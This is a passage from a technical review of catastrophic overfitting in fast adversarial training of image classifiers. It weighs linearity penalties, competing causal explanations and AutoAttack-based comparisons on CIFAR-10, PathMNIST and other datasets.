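De Jorge and colleagues reported that N-FGSM did not collapse at ε = 20 and 24, where it kept 20.6% and 15.3% robust accuracy. They also saw no collapse on a long schedule at ε = 8, where GradAlign collapsed with its default weight. These results don't contradict the later results, because they did not combine large budgets with long training. The experiments with SORA at different budgets stop at ε = 16, so they don't show whether an adaptive step would prevent collapse under the conditions in which N-FGSM fails.

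PathMNIST provides a second argument for the penalty, and a more practical one, since the budget there is the usual ε = 8. These are the averages over three runs with one fixed setting per method:

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 18.8% |
| ELLE | 79.8% | 40.5% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 43.6% |
| PGD-2 | 83.5% | 47.5% |

Adding more noise did not fix N-FGSM, which reached only 20.6% robust accuracy with noise of up to ±3ε. Halving its step size raised robust accuracy to 37.1%, but the same setting lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. Raising ELLE's weight from 1,000 to 4,000 gave 83.5% clean and 43.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as SORA. However, linearity penalties do not always work. GradAlign reached at most 8.7% robust accuracy on PathMNIST across the five weights that Teymourian and colleagues tried.

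SORA's lead on this dataset should also count for less, because its developers chose two of its three settings there. With a numerator of 0.05 instead of 0.02, its robust accuracy dropped to between 20% and 24%. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images for which they did no tuning, N-FGSM was slightly more robust than SORA (49.3% compared with 48.6%). On PathMNIST, a second attack step improved robustness more than either the penalty or the adaptive step did.

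## Does local linearity cause robustness or only accompany it?

Robust networks usually have a nearly linear loss, and networks that collapse during one-step training lose that linearity, but both patterns are correlations. CURE and LLR depend on the claim that low curvature produces robustness. GradAlign and ELLE depend on a logically independent claim, that lost linearity causes catastrophic overfitting.

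### Whether low curvature makes a network robust

A linear loss can still be steep, as 0.5 + t is, so linearity alone can't make a network robust. The bound behind LLR guarantees robustness when the loss is close to linear around the image, its gradient is small, and its value at the image is low.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network to have low curvature, without adversarial training, and it became fairly robust. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it shows that low curvature causes robustness only if the training changed nothing else that affects robustness. The penalty in their method, CURE, also falls when a network's gradients simply get smaller, as they did in experiments by Srinivas and colleagues.

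Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, measured gradient size and curvature while adding various penalties to adversarial training. Gradient size is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and curvature is the sum of the absolute values of the 20 largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian. AdvLC is their own penalty, which limits how much an attack changes the class scores. These are the results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 test images at the end of training, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8:

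| Training | Gradient size | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 276.0 | 17.22 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| One-step | 48.0 | 0.230 | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| One-step + GradAlign | 34.5 | 0.074 | 81.4% | 34.0% |
| One-step + gradient penalty | 25.0 | 0.059 | 83.6% | 36.0% |
| One-step + CURE | 18.9 | 0.018 | 82.5% | 39.3% |
| One-step + AdvLC | 20.1 | 0.049 | 82.7% | 42.7% |
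| PGD-10 | 30.9 | 0.117 | 83.6% | 40.4% |
| PGD-10 + CURE | 17.9 | 0.020 | 82.7% | 42.4% |
| PGD-10 + AdvLC | 18.0 | 0.033 | 82.2% | 45.1% |

When Li and Spratling added CURE to one-step training, curvature fell by more than 90% and gradient size by about 60%, so either change could explain the 5-point gain in robust accuracy. GradAlign reduced curvature to a third and gradient size by only 28%, and robust accuracy didn't improve.

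The two PGD-10 networks with penalties are a better test because their gradients are almost the same size. The AdvLC network was 2.7 points more robust than the CURE network even though it was less locally linear, with about 1.6 times the curvature.

Gradient size doesn't fully explain robustness either. Networks trained with plain PGD-10 had larger gradients and over six times the curvature of those given one-step training with CURE, yet their robust accuracy was slightly higher. One reason may be that Li and Spratling measured both quantities at the unaltered images, while an attacker moves away from them. Their networks also use ReLU, and the Hessian doesn't capture its kinks. They acknowledge this problem, but found in further experiments that their measure still follows changes in curvature.

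Even if smaller gradients explain CURE's success, low curvature could still be the underlying cause, because a cross-entropy loss that is straight on both sides of an image may have to be shallow. To separate this indirect effect from any direct effect of curvature, researchers would have to lower curvature while holding gradient size fixed. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues came closest to this and gained less than 2 points, so the direct effect seems small.

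### How weak attacks and high curvature reinforce each other

Li and Spratling also explain why adversarial training shrinks gradients. To first order, an attack changes the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient entry times the change in the pixel, and training pushes each of these products down. This shrinks a gradient entry towards zero if the attack moved the pixel in the direction of the entry's sign, but makes the entry grow in magnitude if the attack moved the pixel the opposite way. A poor attack therefore shrinks the gradients less than a good one.

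An attack's effectiveness here is the rise in loss it causes divided by the rise PGD-50 causes. Effectiveness fell steadily during adversarial training while curvature rose, even in PGD-10 runs that never collapsed.

One experiment tested the direction of influence between local linearity and robustness by weakening the training attack. It shortened PGD-20 perturbations or reversed the signs of some entries, then trained an already robust network on them for one epoch. The weaker the attack, the higher the network's curvature afterwards. Reversing more than half the signs caused catastrophic overfitting.

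Higher curvature also seems to weaken attacks. In these networks, and in others with random noise added to their weights, both FGSM and PGD-10 became less effective as curvature rose, and FGSM's effectiveness fell faster. This evidence is weaker because changing the weights changes more than curvature. But together the experiments suggest a feedback loop in which weak attacks let curvature grow, which weakens the attacks further.

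A linearity penalty would interrupt this loop and prevent the collapse even if something other than lost linearity had started it. The success of GradAlign and ELLE therefore shows that lost linearity is probably part of the process, but not that it comes first.

### Whether a network can lose its linearity and stay robust

High linearity is sufficient to prevent the collapse if no network collapses while its loss remains linear. It is necessary if every network that loses its linearity collapses. Sivashankar and Selvam tested both conditions on CIFAR-10 with a small network of two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained four versions with FGSM at ε = 16: one without a penalty, one with GradAlign, one with an orthogonality penalty, and one with both. During training, they measured local linearity and PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 test images.

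The orthogonality penalty, which they applied to the fully connected layers, is

$$\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2$$

where W is a layer's weight matrix and I the identity matrix. When the penalty is zero, multiplying by W doesn't change the length of any vector, so the layer can't amplify a perturbation. The idea comes from Parseval networks, which keep their weight matrices nearly orthogonal to limit how far each layer can stretch its input.

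Without GradAlign, robust accuracy kept rising after linearity had fallen considerably. It then declined and recovered, although linearity was by then almost zero. The decline and recovery happened between epochs 20 and 60 without any penalty, and between epochs 10 and 30 with the orthogonality penalty. With GradAlign, linearity stayed high and robust accuracy never declined. The orthogonality penalty didn't stop linearity from falling, whereas GradAlign made the weights more orthogonal as a side effect.

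Sivashankar and Selvam conclude that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. The evidence that it is not necessary is suggestive at best. Their network was far smaller than the usual ResNet-18, in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw linearity and robustness disappear in the same epoch. PGD-10 uses gradients, which are least reliable when linearity is near zero, so gradient masking could explain part of the recovery. A gradient-free attack on the recovered network would settle whether it does.

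In one run by Pan, the directions of the one-step attack and PGD on validation images stayed closely aligned to the end of training, with a cosine of 0.85, and accuracy under PGD-10 was 59%. On test images, the same network had only 25.6% accuracy under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to memorization of the validation images, which is puzzling because training should not have used them. The run is weak evidence that local linearity is insufficient for robustness, because the cosine was measured only on validation images and the loss around the test images may well have been nonlinear.

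### A distorted boundary along the attack direction

The other explanations of the collapse do not start from linearity. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trace the collapse to the fixed length of the FGSM step, which allows errors at points between the image and the attacked point. They call these errors decision boundary distortion.

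To measure this distortion, they took the images that a network classifies correctly both unaltered and after a full FGSM step. They tested each image at 100 points along that step and calculated the share of images that the network misclassified at one or more points. The example image, with loss 0.5 + t − t²/8, would count as distorted.

In a 200-epoch run with a random start at ε = 8, distortion appeared at epoch 22, exactly when accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. Around epoch 45, the distortion disappeared and robustness returned. At about epoch 72, the distortion came back and robustness collapsed again, both permanently. During this last collapse, the squared length of the gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value.

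The timing is striking, but distortion nearly describes the collapse itself, since a network that resists full FGSM steps but not PGD may well be vulnerable to shorter steps. An intervention by Kim and colleagues is more informative. They checked a few equally spaced points along each attack and trained on the first one that fooled the network. With three such points, training never collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.3%, compared with 0.0% for the random start and 39.4% for PGD-7 training.

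As a control, they computed the average perturbation length that their method used in each epoch and gave every image that same length in ordinary random-start training. This run collapsed, so it matters that each image gets a length suited to the loss around it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also finds that images differ, since training on those with large gradients collapsed at smaller step sizes than training on those with small gradients.

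In this account, the fixed step length allows the loss to become nonlinear, which makes FGSM fail. But one-step training can also fail without distortion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with a single step of DeepFool, whose length depends on a linear estimate of the distance to the class boundary. This training also collapsed, but no new boundary appeared along the attack direction. Longer perturbations remained more effective than shorter ones, and DeepFool's own perturbations became too short to work.

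If a DeepFool step is too short, the linear estimate of the distance was wrong. Nonlinearity was therefore probably present in both kinds of collapse, while distortion was present in only one. Researchers could test whether only bends along the attack line matter by measuring gradient alignment in a network trained with Kim and colleagues' method. If alignment at random points fell to near zero and the network remained robust, robustness would not require general linearity.

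### Features planted in the data

None of this explains why the loss becomes curved. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason in the data. They gave each class its own coarse pattern of light and dark areas and added it to every training and test image of that class. The pattern changes each pixel by β, measured in the same units as ε. A network can identify the class from the pattern alone, but an attacker can erase the pattern if β is at most ε.

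They then trained an 18-layer ResNet with FGSM at ε = 4 and ε = 6, values at which training on the original CIFAR-10 images doesn't collapse. If β was much smaller than ε, the network didn't use the patterns and trained normally. If β was much larger, it used the patterns and was robust. When β and ε were similar, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. The effect also appeared on other datasets and with a larger network.

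To see what the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on images without patterns and on images with the patterns of other classes. With β = 8 and ε = 6, the network with ordinary training used only the patterns, while the PGD-trained network combined them with the original image content. The FGSM-trained network also combined the two until its training collapsed around epoch 8, then relied on the patterns alone.

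The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images, rose steeply before epoch 8 under both PGD and FGSM training. It then levelled off under PGD training but rose sharply under FGSM training, ending about 100 times as high. FGSM and PGD training on the original CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 showed the same pattern. Rising curvature therefore isn't enough to cause a collapse as long as the training attack can still find high-loss points and hold the curvature down.

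Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that networks must become more nonlinear to combine easy features with robust ones, and that this nonlinearity eventually breaks FGSM. Once FGSM fails, nothing forces the network to keep the harder features, so it drops them. In a control experiment, they removed any component of the original images that overlapped with the patterns, so that a simple linear classifier could use the patterns without interference. Curvature stayed low, and no combination of β and ε led to a collapse.

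This account treats nonlinearity as a step in the causal chain, and it has the best evidence of the explanations because the researchers produced the collapse by changing the data. The control is imperfect because removing the overlap also makes the task easier. But PGD training, GradAlign and N-FGSM all prevented the collapse on the planted data when they were strong enough, and stronger settings of GradAlign and N-FGSM gave lower curvature. A decisive test would be to raise curvature directly, on unmodified data at a budget where FGSM is normally stable, and check whether training collapses.

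Changing natural data has more limited effects. Removing the fine detail (high frequencies) from CIFAR-10 images stopped FGSM training from collapsing at ε = 8 and raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%. Training still collapsed at ε = 16, so fine detail can't be the whole cause.

One of their results also bears on the apparent recovery in Sivashankar and Selvam's network. After a collapse on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with planted patterns, even PGD could not find adversarial examples, but AutoAttack could. So a network that seems robust to PGD after losing its linearity may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

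### Features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes the lost features differently. Some features belong to several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help a network rule out the remaining classes, but they also raise the score of a wrong class. The paper argues that a network learns them early in adversarial training and later drops them to reduce the training loss further.

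The measure averages how much each internal feature contributes to a class's score in the last layer, over the attacked test images of that class. It then computes the cosine between these averages for every ordered pair of different classes and adds up the positive values, so the maximum for ten classes is 90. Under PGD training at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. After one-step training collapsed, it was 2.1.

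Wei and colleagues call the forgetting of shared features an underlying mechanism of the collapse, but this experiment can't show that. They measured one-step training at only three points (at epoch 10, at the most robust checkpoint and after the collapse), so it is unknown whether the forgetting or the collapse came first. Ordinarily trained networks also have low totals, and a collapsed network is in effect training on clean images. The collapse could therefore have caused the loss of shared features. Nonlinearity plays no role in this account, so it would be a symptom or a separate effect.

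One test is to preserve the shared features during one-step training and see whether the collapse still happens. The researchers' theory predicts that softened labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes, preserve these features. Pan's FGSM runs used softened labels and still collapsed around epoch 20 with all three random seeds. This counts against the explanation, although Pan didn't measure whether the shared features survived until the collapse.

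### Learned triggers

A backdoored network behaves normally unless an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes the network give a fixed answer. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that collapsed networks treat FGSM perturbations similarly. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the network.

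Kim and colleagues had already found a sign of this. Their collapsed network classified 84.5% of test images correctly before an FGSM attack and 95.1% after it. When they attacked only the correctly classified images, accuracy was 84.4%. The attack therefore caused almost no new errors and corrected about two thirds of the existing ones. A bend in the loss can explain why an attack does no harm, but the trigger account better explains why it corrects errors.

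Zhao and colleagues tested whether the perturbations for each class have a common component. During training, they kept a running average of the attack directions for each class and added a penalty that pushes new attack directions away from that average. Without the penalty, the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a random start at ε = 16 collapsed to 0.0% by the end of training. The penalty raised this to 14.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.8% to 73.3%. It also prevented the collapse with a second network and on CIFAR-100.

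This supports the trigger account but doesn't rule out linearity. The penalty can affect the weights only by acting on the input gradient, as GradAlign's penalty does, so it may also straighten the loss. Other observations fit the trigger account less well. In the collapsed network, the attack directions for different classes overlapped almost completely, so any class-specific trigger must be a small part of them. In the planted-pattern experiments, FGSM perturbations stopped resembling the patterns after the collapse, even though the network depended on those patterns.

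Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights unusually far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers kept training stable in all three runs at ε = 16, with 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas an ordinary penalty on weight size did not prevent the loss of robustness. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, but its penalty may have been too weak to maintain linearity, so this result doesn't show that linearity is irrelevant.

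If triggers cause the collapse, the loss's nonlinearity is a symptom that appears because the network has learned to respond to the perturbation. Measuring gradient alignment in networks trained with the outlier penalty would test this. If those networks stayed robust despite low alignment, losing linearity could not be what destroys robustness. Researchers could also extract triggers from a collapsed network and plant them in new training data, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

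### Weight drift that the training loss doesn't register

Pan examines the weights to find out why training doesn't repair the damage. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, Pan saved the current weights and their exponential moving average, which changes more slowly because it includes many earlier versions. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse.

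Pan then mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions, recomputing the attack for each mixture:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w)$$

Here w̄ is the average, w is the current weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Most of that drop in robustness came after α = 0.6. Since the training loss hardly changes along this path, training does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

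This explains why a collapsed network rarely recovers, but not what starts the drift. The drift could be random, as Pan assumes for a method that adds penalties to keep the class scores of clean and attacked images close together. Two of four runs with that method collapsed. When Pan reset the weights to their average whenever validation robustness dropped by more than 8 points, none of four runs collapsed. The same reset didn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average drifted too. Pan concludes that the drift there has a persistent direction, so something must be pushing the weights.

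The drift also seems to be spread across the network. When Pan restored the parts that had changed most to their earlier values, robust accuracy rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. This contrasts with the single filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in their four-filter network and makes it less likely that a few outlying weights are responsible.

In Pan's account, weight drift might reduce robustness by making the loss less linear, or it might cause both changes separately, with linearity lost first. The one-step and PGD directions diverged before robustness fell, which fits either explanation. Resetting the weights can't separate the two because it restores both linearity and robustness. A better test would be to let the weights drift while a penalty keeps the loss locally linear, and check whether the model stays robust.

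*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) proposes rapid growth of the mixed Hessian as a possible cause of catastrophic overfitting. The term usually refers to second derivatives taken once with respect to a weight and once with respect to a pixel, which determine how much a small change in the weights alters the input gradient. If they grow large, an ordinary training step could change the gradient's direction at many images at once, and the loss would then stop being locally linear. As a remedy, the paper proposes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To confirm the order of events, researchers would need to see the mixed Hessian grow before gradient alignment falls, and then show that limiting its growth keeps the loss linear.

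## How the methods fare against strong standardized attacks

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from the developers of each method, who also chose the attack. We can't compare these numbers directly, because each can overstate the accuracy under the worst permitted changes to the input by an amount that depends on the attack and the network. SOAR's PGD result overstated it by at least 36 points.

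### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to give every defence the same strong test. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they ran it on 49 networks from published deterministic defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two of them use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts PGD's step size automatically. APGD takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε, which is long enough to cross the permitted region. It checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the best value has not improved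 since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. The long early steps explore the permitted region, and the shorter later steps refine the best result.

APGD also has momentum. It moves three quarters of the way to the point where plain PGD would land, then adds a quarter of its previous move. On the example loss, 0.5 + t − t²/8, suppose the attack stays between t = 0 and t = 8. The first step ends at t = 8, where FGSM also lands and the loss is only 0.5. The slope there is negative, so plain PGD with such a long step would jump between t = 0 and t = 8 without ever fooling the model. APGD goes three quarters of the way back, to t = 2, then adds a quarter of its previous move of 8 and ends at t = 4, the peak of the loss. It hits the peak exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but any point well inside the interval would have fooled the model.

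The first APGD attack uses the gradient of the cross-entropy to increase that loss. This can fail when a network is very confident, because the gradient may round to zero at ordinary numerical precision. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant could cause this without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found the problem in a published CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy but 40.2% under all of AutoAttack. PGD became much more effective when they first divided the network's scores by a constant.

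For the second APGD attack, they introduced an objective that such rescaling can't affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. With z for the scores and y for the correct class,

$$\text{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. It becomes positive only when the network gives a wrong answer.

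AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to raise one particular wrong class t above the correct one:

$$\text{Targeted DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Targeted APGD-DLR tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, one at a time. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, so there the attack resembles the Multi-Targeted attack used for LLR. It was also the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks. On the networks Croce and Hein tested, the robust accuracy it measured was never more than 12 percentage points above that of the most effective attack, while the gap for APGD on cross-entropy was as large as 89 points.

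The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. It works much like DeepFool but aims at one target class at a time, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the network's scores closer to a misclassification. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

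An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because the attacks can succeed on different images. One defence in the 2020 tests made the network's output jump abruptly as the image changed, so its gradients were a poor guide for attacks. The network kept 40.0% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy, 32.3% under targeted APGD, 79.3% under FAB and 20.4% under Square, but it classified only 18.5% of the images correctly under all four.

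The test can still overestimate robustness. When Croce and Hein ran Square on the same network with 10,000 queries from each of ten starting points, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, so even 18.5% was far too high. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Networks with random components need modified attacks, and on ImageNet the targeted attacks try only nine classes, fewer than 1% of the possible wrong answers.

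### CURE and LLR

Before AutoAttack existed, Qin and colleagues independently tested a published CURE network with their Multi-Targeted attack at ε = 8 and measured a robust accuracy of 37.57%. They then trained their own version with softplus and a different learning-rate schedule, and it reached 45.43%. They attribute the improvement largely to the schedule.

Adversarial training also improved, from 44.54% for a published network to 48.79% for a newly trained one, but CURE's deficit still shrank from 7.0 points to 3.4. This suggests that about half of the original gap came from the training recipe rather than the penalty. The split is approximate because the published networks may have differed in other ways.

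Croce and Hein obtained the original CURE networks from their developers and downloaded the LLR network. Here are their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with two adversarially trained networks for comparison:

| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.7% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 43.5% | 33.7% |
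| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.4% | 41.7% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| LLR, WideResNet-40-8 | 52.8% | 55.7% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Random-start FGSM, ResNet-18 | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% |
| PGD, WideResNet-34-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

CURE lost about 3 points of accuracy on each network. The drop came from changing the attack's objective, since APGD on cross-entropy gave almost the same accuracies as the original PGD-20 test. The Square results also remove the concern that SPSA was too weak to reveal gradient masking in CURE. Square left CURE's networks about 6 points more accurate than APGD on cross-entropy did, whereas it left SOAR's less accurate. CURE's robustness was therefore real, though a little lower than reported.

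CURE does worse in the comparison with one-step training. The random-start network of Wong and colleagues, also a ResNet-18, was 9.5 points more accurate than CURE's under the same test and 2.9 points more accurate on clean images. The training recipes differed, and the results of Qin and colleagues suggest that a better recipe would help CURE considerably, but the published version was a poor replacement even for training with a simple one-step attack.

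LLR's accuracy under AutoAttack almost exactly matched the original result. Of 49 networks, it was the only one whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. This reflects the thoroughness of the original test by Qin and colleagues, which used far more computation than AutoAttack.

LLR ranked fifth of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8. The top three used additional data or pretraining, and the fourth was a larger, adversarially trained WideResNet-34-20 with 53.4% robust accuracy. TRADES reached 53.1%, though at a slightly smaller budget of about 7.9. In 2020, LLR was therefore about as robust as the best adversarial training without extra data.

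LLR's more impressive result, 47.0% on ImageNet at ε = 4, was not part of this re-test. The only ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at that budget was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell 5.8 points, from a reported 33.4% to 27.6%. LLR led adversarial training by 7.3 points, so it would still be ahead if its accuracy fell by the same amount and the adversarially trained network it was compared with lost nothing. But the 47.0% was measured with a weaker attack than the one used on CIFAR-10, so the true lead is uncertain.

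### GradAlign and ELLE on equal terms

The best direct comparison of linearity penalties comes from Abad Rocamora and colleagues. They trained the same ResNet-18 variant with each method on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, repeated every run with three random seeds, and tested the results with AutoAttack:

| Training | Robust, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 16 | Clean, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 24.77% | 59.6% |
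| N-FGSM | 44.81% | 20.59% | 61.2% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% | 44.4% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% | 59.2% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% | 52.5% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% | 59.7% |
| LLR | 42.18% | 16.92% | 42.8% |

The table's LLR is a simplified version that uses one random point instead of a search. Both LLR and CURE appear to train on FGSM images, although the paper never states this outright. It groups them with one-step methods, and LLR training collapsed when the penalty was weak and the budget large, which is typical of one-step adversarial training. The accuracies also suggest FGSM training. CURE's 43.60% is about 10 points above the 33.7% that the original CURE ResNet-18 scored under AutoAttack, and ELLE, which applies its penalty at random points, gave very little robustness when Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it without an attack. The table therefore compares ways of supporting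 a one-step attack and can't show whether CURE or LLR could replace it.

At ε = 8, the choice of penalty makes little difference. GradAlign and ELLE-A are within half a point of N-FGSM, which has no penalty, and all the one-step methods are 2 to 5 points behind PGD-10 training. GradAlign's 44.66% is about 3 points lower than the 47.6% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured under PGD-50-10. The figure for PGD-10 training fell by a similar amount, from 50.0% to 46.95%, so the stronger test hardly changes the gap between the two methods.

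The gap between the methods depends strongly on the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 2, every method in the full comparison, including PGD-10 training, had a robust accuracy between 78.6% and 79.1%. At ε = 16, N-FGSM was 4 points behind PGD-10 training, and the linearity methods were more than 6 points behind. GradAlign and LLR also varied greatly between runs at ε = 16, with a standard deviation of 15 points in GradAlign's clean accuracy.

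On CIFAR-10, ELLE-A did better than N-FGSM by one to two points from ε = 20 upwards. But the accuracies at those budgets were only 11% to 15%, and guessing would give 10%, so the penalty's advantage there is real but matters little.

The evidence for the penalty is stronger on SVHN. At ε = 12, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.2% to 26.4%, while PGD-10 training reached 33.0%. At ε = 8, adding ELLE-A changed N-FGSM's accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, and ELLE and ELLE-A on their own were about 4 points below N-FGSM.

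GradAlign was unreliable on the other datasets. Its average on SVHN at ε = 8 was 27.9% with a standard deviation of 19.6 points, which is consistent with two successful runs and one complete collapse. The CIFAR-100 results at ε = 8 have the same pattern, and at ε = 10 all three runs fell to zero. ELLE and ELLE-A did not collapse in any of these tests.

ELLE-A also improved other one-step methods. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that adding it to a one-step version of TRADES raised robust accuracy at ε = 8 from 0.01% to 17.6%. A one-step version of AdvMixUp, which mixes clean and attacked images in training, went from 0% to 38.2%. Because gradient masking can't easily inflate accuracy on this test, these gains are good evidence that the penalty prevents collapse. Neither method became competitive, though, since N-FGSM alone reached 44.8%.

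### Retests across architectures and medical images

Teymourian and colleagues retrained many of the same methods for their 2026 study of SORA. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant, GradAlign reached 42.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and random-start FGSM reached 42.48%, with almost identical clean accuracy. GradAlign's original 2.5-point advantage under PGD had disappeared.

The GradAlign penalty still protected against collapse. On a standard ResNet-18, random-start training averaged 14.2% robust accuracy because some runs collapsed, and on a WideResNet it fell to 0% in every run. GradAlign kept 42.5% on the ResNet-18 and 43.6% on the WideResNet. N-FGSM gave the same protection without a penalty and scored about 1.5 points higher on each network.

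ELLE, by contrast, failed on the WideResNet, averaging 16.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on CIFAR-100. Teymourian and colleagues trace this kind of failure to numerical overflow. The squared error sometimes became so large that multiplying it by a weight in the thousands disrupted training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had successfully trained a WideResNet with ELLE, so the failure may depend on the implementation.

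PathMNIST, the set of colorectal-tissue images, separates the methods much more clearly. The table compares the PGD-10 test with AutoAttack there, at ε = 8, and gives the CIFAR-10 results for the same network:

| Training | PathMNIST, PGD-10 | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 54.5% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| PGD-2 | 47.5% | 40.8% | 42.3% |
| SORA | 43.6% | 35.5% | 43.8% |
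| ELLE | 40.5% | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| N-FGSM | 18.8% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Random start | 1.7% | 1.0% | 42.5% |
| GradAlign | 0.8% | 0.8% | 42.5% |

N-FGSM's accuracy was 18.8% under PGD-10 but close to zero under stronger attack. Accuracy with Lin and colleagues' penalty on abnormal images fell similarly, from 23.8% to 1.9%. Methods that looked equally good on CIFAR-10 can therefore fail almost completely on other images, and PGD-10 can understate how badly they fail.

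SORA and ELLE both kept substantial robustness. SORA's lead over ELLE shrank from 3.0 points under PGD-10 to 0.9 under AutoAttack, which is less than the variation between runs. ELLE's penalty and SORA's adaptive step size therefore gave about equal robustness on this dataset. Both methods were about 15 points behind PGD-10 training, a far larger gap than on CIFAR-10.

SORA led N-FGSM by 18.6% to 15.5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, N-FGSM led by 0.1 to 2.3 points on three of the four architectures tested, and the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other on the fourth. Teymourian and colleagues nonetheless describe SORA as the only fast method that consistently matches or surpasses the best results.

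### RobustBench and the FastAT Benchmark

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack is therefore consistent, but the networks may differ in everything else. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, note that the leading entries range from ResNets to vision transformers and use very different amounts of training. The leaders also increasingly train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. If those images resemble the test images closely enough, measured robustness may be too high.

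In 2020, the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had been trained with additional data. It kept 59.5% accuracy under attack, 6 points more than the best network trained without extra data or pretraining. A high rank in such a comparison may therefore reflect data and scale more than the training objective, so it can't show whether a linearity penalty works better than adversarial training.

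The FastAT Benchmark tries to isolate the effect of the training objective. Pan and Yao reimplemented about 20 methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with the same network and optimizer, softened labels, weight averaging, and no outside data. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a small validation set. They ran each method with three random seeds. The paper does not state the perturbation budget, but the accuracies are consistent with ε = 8.

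These are some of the results under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
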